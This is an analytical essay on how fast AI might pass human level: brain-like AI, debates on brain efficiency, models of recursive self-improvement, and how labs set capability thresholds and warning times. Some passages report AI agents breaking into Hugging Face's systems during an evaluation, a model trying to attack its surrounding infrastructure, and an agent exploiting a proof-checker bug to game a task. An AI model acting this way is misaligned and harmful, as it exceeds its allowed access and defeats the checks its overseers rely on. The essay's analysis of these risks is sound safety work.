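How suddenly this could happen depends on which technology comes last. If engineers can scan and model a brain before they have fast enough computers, the first emulations will be slow, expensive and few. If scanning comes last, computers that can run many copies may already exist.

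### Brain-like AI

Byrnes expects a different kind of human-like system, one that learns by the same method as the human brain without being a copy of anyone. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses roughly one learning method throughout its 100 million or so repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and people with much the same brain design went from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets. From this, Byrnes infers that a fairly simple method can learn almost anything, and that researchers will eventually find it, probably within 5 to 25 years.

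Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would advance faster than language models. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but in his view imitation can't take them beyond what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess, and would look unimpressive for a long time. But Byrnes argues that anything that could stop it from passing human level would also have stopped it from reaching that level.

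He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He says the *AI 2027* forecast assumes millions for language models. He thinks the step would take two years at most, and perhaps less than a week if a single training run were enough. He also believes that a human-level system could learn and run at human speed on a single gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip most AI runs on).

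Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano. It holds that developers could use speed, size and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level, so these advantages would not all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something else would then have to slow progress down, and he cannot see what that would be.

Hanson's part of the debate with Yudkowsky suggests an answer. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and planned to use its tools to build better ones. The tools never made the team radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Byrnes expects many of these insights to be already in some 100,000 papers on how the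 brain works. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* also objects that developers could mix the new method with language models and imitation, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual.

Events since 2025 have weakened Byrnes's claims about language models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at existing human knowledge. By February 2026, months before that proof, Byrnes had stopped predicting that language models would plateau. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said instead that in some respects they would never match a brain, and admitted that he would probably have underestimated their progress. A reader asked why a million copies of a model could not each work for a week and then have what they learned trained into the next version. Byrnes answered that the model would make mistakes, train on them, and grow more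 confident in them. Another reader replied that developers could check the results against experiments or expert review before using them. Lean already provides such a check in mathematics, but most fields have nothing as reliable.

### Whether the brain is near physical limits

Jacob Cannell offers the best defence of the inference that an AI that thinks like a human will stay near human level, because he derives both human-like AI and slower progress from one premise. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain's efficiency is close to the practical limits set by physics. If so, economical AI will have to be brain-like, and once a machine matches the brain, there will be little room for hardware to improve further. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an intelligence explosion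 might make those improvements happen much faster.

Cannell's argument starts from the heat a computer releases when it erases a bit. The minimum, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that reliable parts need about fifty times as much, and he adds energy for wiring and for synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimates that the brain runs on about ten watts and is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit. Its slowness also saves energy, since a similar device running a million times faster would use about ten million watts.

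DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these limits come from engineering rather than physics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy used to represent a bit. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. A digital circuit could in theory multiply two 8-bit numbers using about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 on Cannell's estimate for an analogue circuit. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, and that almost nobody is working on computers that recover this energy.

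The dispute led to a contest for the best technical arguments. One of the winners, spxtr, calculated that a signal in a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose as little as 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, although Cannell had put the theoretical minimum at about 10. A thick cable is very different from a wire on a chip, but a limit set by basic physics would apply to both. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical" of it.

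Two scientists had expressed similar doubts in 2020. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, the fibre that carries its signals. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* gives Cannell some support by reporting that axons may already be close to their physical size limit. But an axon that small could still use far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

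Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his own figures imply that many copies of a human-like mind could run at once. One GPU of 2021 had enough processing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could run about 1,000 copies of it. Cannell estimates that if developers worked out what is still unknown about the brain, they could train such a system in a month or less for about $1 million. Each copy would use a kilowatt or less, and he thinks the world could run billions of them without dramatically increasing its power production.

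Cannell also argues against only one kind of rapid progress, "foom", which *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines as an increase in intelligence by orders of magnitude within days or hours. A commenter on the post expects a slower gain, roughly a hundredfold improvement from software over 6 to 12 months. Limits on hardware do not rule that out, and Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* adds that developers first need algorithms as capable as the brain's, not hardware as efficient. A data centre can run a very capable mind even if it wastes a great deal of power.

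### The weakest step

Benson-Tilsen admits that the division between human-like and unfamiliar minds is loose, but this barely weakens his argument. Developers can copy a system that mixes the two as easily as any other program, and people may still struggle to understand its unfamiliar parts.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a system that is easy to scale would lead to a fast takeoff. The number of copies of a human-level system that developers can run is the available computing power divided by the amount one copy needs to run at human speed. Byrnes estimates that one copy would need a single gaming GPU, which would allow hundreds of millions of copies worldwide. If the first system needs a whole data centre, its developers may be able to run only one copy, and further growth will have to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

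OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that developers could run many human-like agents at once. Those agents lacked lasting memory and probably good judgement. If developers could add both without greatly increasing the computing power each agent needs, they could have thousands of human-level researchers almost immediately. If each agent instead needed a thousand times as much computing power, the same computers could run only about ten.

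Neither C nor c depends on whether the system thinks like a human, except to the extent that Cannell or Byrnes is right about how much computing power a brain-like system needs. Human-like thinking therefore does not by itself show that a system will stay near human level. That claim needs separate evidence that copies will be scarce or slow, or that they will add little to one another's work.

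## How fast the step beyond human level could be

Developers who can run many copies of a human-level system will probably assign some of them to AI research, where they may help build a better system. I. J. Good expected this to lead to an intelligence explosion. Whether he was right depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how much harder the next is to find.

### What counts as fast

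In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Governments could set up new institutions and correct their mistakes during a slow takeoff, but people would have almost no time to react to a fast one, so the outcome would depend on what they had already prepared.

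Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes more than twenty years to double, and even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Such a takeoff could easily count as moderate by Bostrom's definition. Christiano expected AI systems that fall short of human level to transform the economy first, so a takeoff can begin under his test before it begins under Bostrom's definition.

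Although there is no ceiling at human level, all these speeds are still possible, because progress can slow down without ever stopping. If the first new point of ability took a year and each later point took twice as long as the one before, AI would eventually pass any level, but the tenth point alone would take 512 years.

### A model of AI improving AI

The simplest model describes how software efficiency, A, grows. If A doubles, developers need half as much computation to reach the same level of ability. More research effort, R, makes A grow faster, but growth slows as improvements become harder to find. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^(βr) × A^(−β), where r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next.

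Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(β(r − 1)). Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, it takes about 1.15 times as long.

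| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 20 months |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate implying that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, would then add about 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

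The table also shows that the starting pace can matter more than r. If the first doubling takes a month, AI makes the thousandfold gain in under two years even though its progress keeps slowing. If the first doubling takes a year, the same gain takes almost six years even with r at 1.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different model, similarly finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback can begin before anyone can see an acceleration.

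### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which puts r at 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for the pretraining of small models to tenfold a year for all the software behind a modern system. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

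Even a high r may not produce an acceleration, because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would halve the number of experiments each could run. If research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour alone would multiply effort by only √2, and an r of 1.2 would have the effect of an r of 0.6.

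Nobody knows how far labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings of one attempt to measure this inconclusive. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers may need fewer of them. But there is evidence that past algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, researchers may need very large training runs to test or use the best new ideas, so progress would have to wait for more chips.

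AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. If half of a system's computation goes into a process that AI cannot improve, eliminating the other half only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while until the unimproved part limits it. Bottlenecks like these could prevent the explosion that Good expected.

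### What the companies reported in 2026

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

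Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Even if the August figure is slightly off, the rise since February would still be large.

Claude's rising share of the work does not translate directly into faster research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people have to spend time checking Claude's work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the real productivity gain is unclear, according to The Decoder.

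Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still save researchers time, but the number of copies a company can use depends on how many people it has to supervise them.

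OpenAI's researchers use these systems much more than they used to. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep increase after late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that OpenAI is willing to pay for them, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

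There is also some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic that compared AI's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start, and agents have done badly at open-ended research.

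### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if developers stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

1. r, which they set at 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
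3. The number of points the index gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the feedback a little under 60% as strong as required. In the simple model with β = 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last if developers added nothing else.

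The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and engineering is only part of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, also warns that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers.

But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation supports the conclusion that the feedback is too weak only if software has been improving at about the slower rate.

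In a July note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each extra point has probably been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for AI research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the period since early 2025 may understate the current figure. The calibration also leaves out the extra revenue that developers earn from more capable AI and can spend on chips and data, though this feedback works more slowly.

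Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically valuable work. Christiano's test could miss such an acceleration, because AI companies might improve their algorithms very quickly for some time before world output grew noticeably faster. A system that greatly exceeded people only on easily checked tasks would not yet be a superintelligence, but it could already be very good at breaking into computers.

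### Other ways past human level

Recursive improvement is one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe in *From AGI to ASI*. The others are discovering a new approach to building AI, organising many AGI systems into collectives, and scaling up computing power, models and data. Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one can help the others.

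Of the four, only scaling has a record long enough to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the available computing power by 1.5, larger investments by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together these multiply it roughly tenfold a year, or ten billion times over a decade. If that growth continued, developers could run vastly more copies of a human-level system within a few years. If the copies worked together well, they could exceed the abilities of large human organisations, even if no copy became smarter.

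Besides writing better code for their successors, AI systems can produce data that improves the next generation, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games while its basic design stayed the same. They can also divide up work and specialise, which frees computing power to run more agents. An estimate based only on improvements to algorithms could therefore miss part of the feedback that drives recursive improvement.

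Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress on these pathways. Most of these frictions would affect AI whether or not it thinks like people.

| Friction | How it slows progress | Does it depend on human-likeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new data | Partly; it is worst for systems that learn mainly from human text |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | No |
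| Limits of current neural networks | Present methods cannot reach AGI | No, though a more brain-like method might avoid them |
| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort | No |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems cannot form concepts beyond those people already have | Yes |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly and well | No |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments, companies or the public hold AI back | No |

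The abstraction barrier is the friction that best fits the human-likeness argument. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, argues that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot discover fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the methods of calculus.

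AlphaZero is some evidence against a general barrier, since it learned chess concepts that were new to grandmasters. But it could test its ideas in millions of simulated games, and nobody can simulate all of physics. The pace of experiments would limit a machine that had to find new concepts in nature, as Kelly argued. Even then, Genewein and colleagues expect that collectives of AGI systems could far exceed human level by using the concepts people already have.

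Other frictions could slow down a completely alien mind as much as a humanlike one. Keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Developers of human-level AI could run more AI systems as researchers. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, they could run 18 times as many after about 15 months at the same cost. That would compensate for problems that take more thought, but not for experiments that are slower or more expensive.

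The evaluation problem may get worse as AI improves, because a system under strong pressure to raise its score can exploit faults in the test. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker. The bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. If developers used a test like that to select the next generation of AI, they would get systems that were better at exploiting the test but no better at mathematics.

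People could also slow AI down, either on purpose or for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues point out that economic and military competition creates pressure to speed AI up.

### What experts expect

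Byrnes is at the fast end, with his estimate of two years at most for a brain-like system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Narayanan and Kapoor, at the slow end, regard AI as a normal technology that society will have time to absorb. Genewein and colleagues do not commit to a speed, but they think AI may bring a series of large changes instead of a single break when it reaches human level.

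In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, was 8%. These forecasts are now more than a year old and predate the sharp rise in AI-led research at Anthropic.

Clark's 60% does not directly contradict their forecasts of speed, because he was forecasting autonomy. An AI system could build its successor without human help and still take as long as people do. Conversely, METR's review of Anthropic's earlier risk report says the report overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion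 in advance or to rule one out. The evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish, so an acceleration could be under way for months before outsiders learn of it.

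## Human yardsticks in risk assessment

If an acceleration could run for months before outsiders notice it, developers need to decide in advance what evidence will make them act. The largest developers do this with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has committed to stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds compare an AI system with people or measure how much it helps them, so their usefulness depends on how well human performance works as a yardstick for AI.

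### Novices, engineers and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas. OpenAI must have strong safeguards ready before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

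| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
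| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has only the tools of 2021, and compares its researchers with their own output in 2024. These fixed dates are useful because a company that compared each model only with its predecessor could see ten small increases in capability without finding any of them alarming.

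Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on a rate of progress rather than a type of worker. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it concerns AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to this threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

Google DeepMind relies on tests of dangerous abilities. Shah and colleagues explain that the company defines a level of ability at which misuse could occur, matches it to a score on a set of tasks, and prepares safeguards by the time it expects a model to reach that score. Their broader safety plan does use a human yardstick, covering systems that perform up to the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

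The three companies therefore measure different things. OpenAI's novice threshold covers what a person can do with the system, DeepMind's percentile covers what the system can do alone, and Anthropic's doubling covers the pace of a whole research organisation. A model could double the pace of a company's research while falling well short of the 99th percentile on most tasks.

### When the comparison misleads

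A system can be dangerous long before it matches people overall. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice succeeds at each of the first four 90% of the time but at the fifth only 1% of the time. The novice will complete about 0.7% of such projects. A system that helps only with the fifth step, but raises the success rate there to 90%, raises the completion rate to 59%. A test of whether the system matches an expert would correctly find that it doesn't, but would miss this danger. OpenAI's novice threshold would catch the danger because it measures what the person and the system achieve together.

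Tests built from human tasks also stop being informative once a system passes them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Scores in cybersecurity have risen faster. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The ratio of successes to failures rose from 0.37 to about 3.2. Another rise by the same factor would bring the score to 96%, leaving almost no room to measure further progress.

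A perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability. A model that solves all 20 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate on such tasks as low as about 86%, but it might also be able to solve far harder ones. Passing the test also changes what a developer has to prove. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case, or structured argument that a system is safe. In one, the developer uses test results to argue that the system can't cause a given harm. Once the system passes, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, using evidence from people who have tried to get past them. Shah and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to turn that evidence into an estimate of overall risk.

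Models may also pass through "expert level" too quickly for developers to act. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on its Critical safeguards for self-improvement by the time a model reaches High. That will work only if models reach the level of a mid-career engineer (High) long enough before that of a superhuman scientist (Critical). The alternative test for Critical, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is a new generation of models every four weeks. If the company waited three months to be sure, it would have about three new generations by then.

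Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. In August it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. On 9 November it assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the company's threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic said in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

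An outside measurement could not have settled the question. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. A doubling is well within that interval, and not all of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the missing details could help others go faster. A company that waited for statistical certainty before acting would have had to let the acceleration continue for some time.

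### From High to Critical

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity within seven months. In December 2025, the company announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

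By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI needed these newer, more laborious tests because a perfect score on the original could not show the full extent of Astra's abilities.

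A serious incident had already happened below the Critical threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. The company later built a simulation to see whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. The more capable model behaved better in this simulation, so a threshold based on ability alone leaves out part of the risk.

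OpenAI's framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required the company to halt further development until they were specified. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, while other work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, along with stronger isolation and new monitoring. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. On 1 September, 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

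That was quick, and OpenAI could build on the safeguards it had been strengthening since February. But a company that needs a year to build a safeguard has to start before results show that the safeguard is needed.

### How early to set the warning

How early a warning has to come depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how fast the relevant ability grows. Suppose the ability doubles every D months and the safeguards take L months to build. If a company starts work only when a system reaches the dangerous level, the ability will have grown to 2^(L/D) times that level by the time the safeguards are ready. With L = 12, that is 8 times the dangerous level if D = 4 and about 3.3 times if D = 7.

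If a safeguard takes time L to build and the ability doubles every D, the company must start building by the time the ability reaches 1/2^(L/D) of the dangerous level. For a safeguard that takes a year, this warning level is one eighth of the dangerous level if the ability doubles every four months, and about 30% if it doubles every seven. If the danger begins when a system can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the company must start when the system can complete 5-hour tasks in the first case and about 12-hour tasks in the second.

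| Time to build the safeguard | Warning level if ability doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 74% |
| 7.5 months | 27% | 48% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |

The middle row matches a real project. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and before its deadline of 1 January. In that time, an ability that doubles every four months would have grown about 3.7-fold.

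OpenAI's models reached its High and Critical cyber thresholds about seven months apart. A twelve-month safeguard project that began when the first High model came out would have finished in February 2027, five months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical. If the relevant ability was doubling every four months, the Critical threshold required about 3.4 times as much ability as the High threshold. It would have had to require 8 times as much to leave twelve months for the project.

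Planners don't know D in advance, and underestimating the pace shortens their lead time more than they might expect. Suppose they expect the ability to double every seven months and set the warning at 30% of the dangerous level, but it actually doubles every four months. They will have less than seven months instead of twelve, and the system will be at about 2.4 times the dangerous level when they finish. If they instead expect a doubling every four months and set the warning at one eighth of the dangerous level, but the ability doubles every seven, they will have 21 months and finish nine months early.

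Acceleration shortens the warning further. In the previous section's example with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes four months, the first three take ten and a half, so even a warning at one eighth comes six weeks too late.

Companies also test one model at a time, so measured ability rises in jumps. If a model falls just short of a warning level set at one eighth of the dangerous level, and its successor is four times as capable, the successor will already be at about half the dangerous level when the company tests it. That leaves about one doubling, or four months at the faster pace. Testing models during training as well as afterwards would make these jumps smaller.

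### DeepMind's assumptions

The warning-time calculation assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption in their 2025 plan, and also assume that there is no ceiling at human level. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want a plan that a company could carry out quickly at any time, and they concentrate on measures that fit existing training methods. Other approaches might offer stronger guarantees, but might not be ready soon enough.

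They assume that automated research could keep accelerating itself, leaving people very little calendar time to notice and fix new problems. In response, they propose that AI take on more of the safety work as well.

They then assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption ties progress to inputs rather than time. If every tenfold increase in effective computing power produces the same gain, progress is equally continuous whether that increase takes a year or a month. A safety team that needs three months to study each step could keep up if steps took a year, but if they took a month, three more would happen before it finished studying one. The plan could therefore fail because progress is too fast, even if its continuity assumption is correct.

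Continuity also allows Shah and colleagues to defer the new risks that superintelligence would bring. They face what they call an evidence dilemma, because they have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. They respond by giving priority to risks whose path they can foresee and planning for the next several steps up in scale. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since safeguards for a machine that nobody can yet describe might be useless.

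The 99th-percentile limit applies to a single system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that merely automating existing human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. Many copies of a system within the limit might together amount to a superintelligence. A company could then face the deferred problem just by buying more chips, so the limit should apply to everything the company runs.

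If general ability did jump, forecasts of when a model would reach each threshold would fail first. Developers would also lose the chance to test their safeguards on a slightly weaker system, which is how Shah and colleagues expect to discover faulty assumptions. Developers would suddenly need the research that the plan had deferred. Access controls and isolation would still be in place, but developers would have designed them for a weaker system. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

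Epoch's index has risen at roughly 15 points a year since 2024, which supports the continuity assumption for general ability. But a specific danger can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an attack works only if all ten of its steps succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete 11% of attacks, while one with a 95% success rate per step will complete 60%. A company that tested only whole attacks might see a jump that it could have anticipated by testing each step.

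### The costs of being wrong

People who accept the underestimation argument will want to prepare for AI to pass through human level quickly, while those who accept the human-likeness argument will be more willing to rely on it happening slowly. Either group could be wrong, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

Developers are already using more computing power and delaying models for the sake of safety. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases and mentions that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). It also delayed pre-training its next model by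 at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks is a substantial delay because, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei points out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Caution can also make people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate work to fix security flaws. The loss could be large. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. While defenders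 wait for access to such a tool, attackers may find the same flaws by other means.

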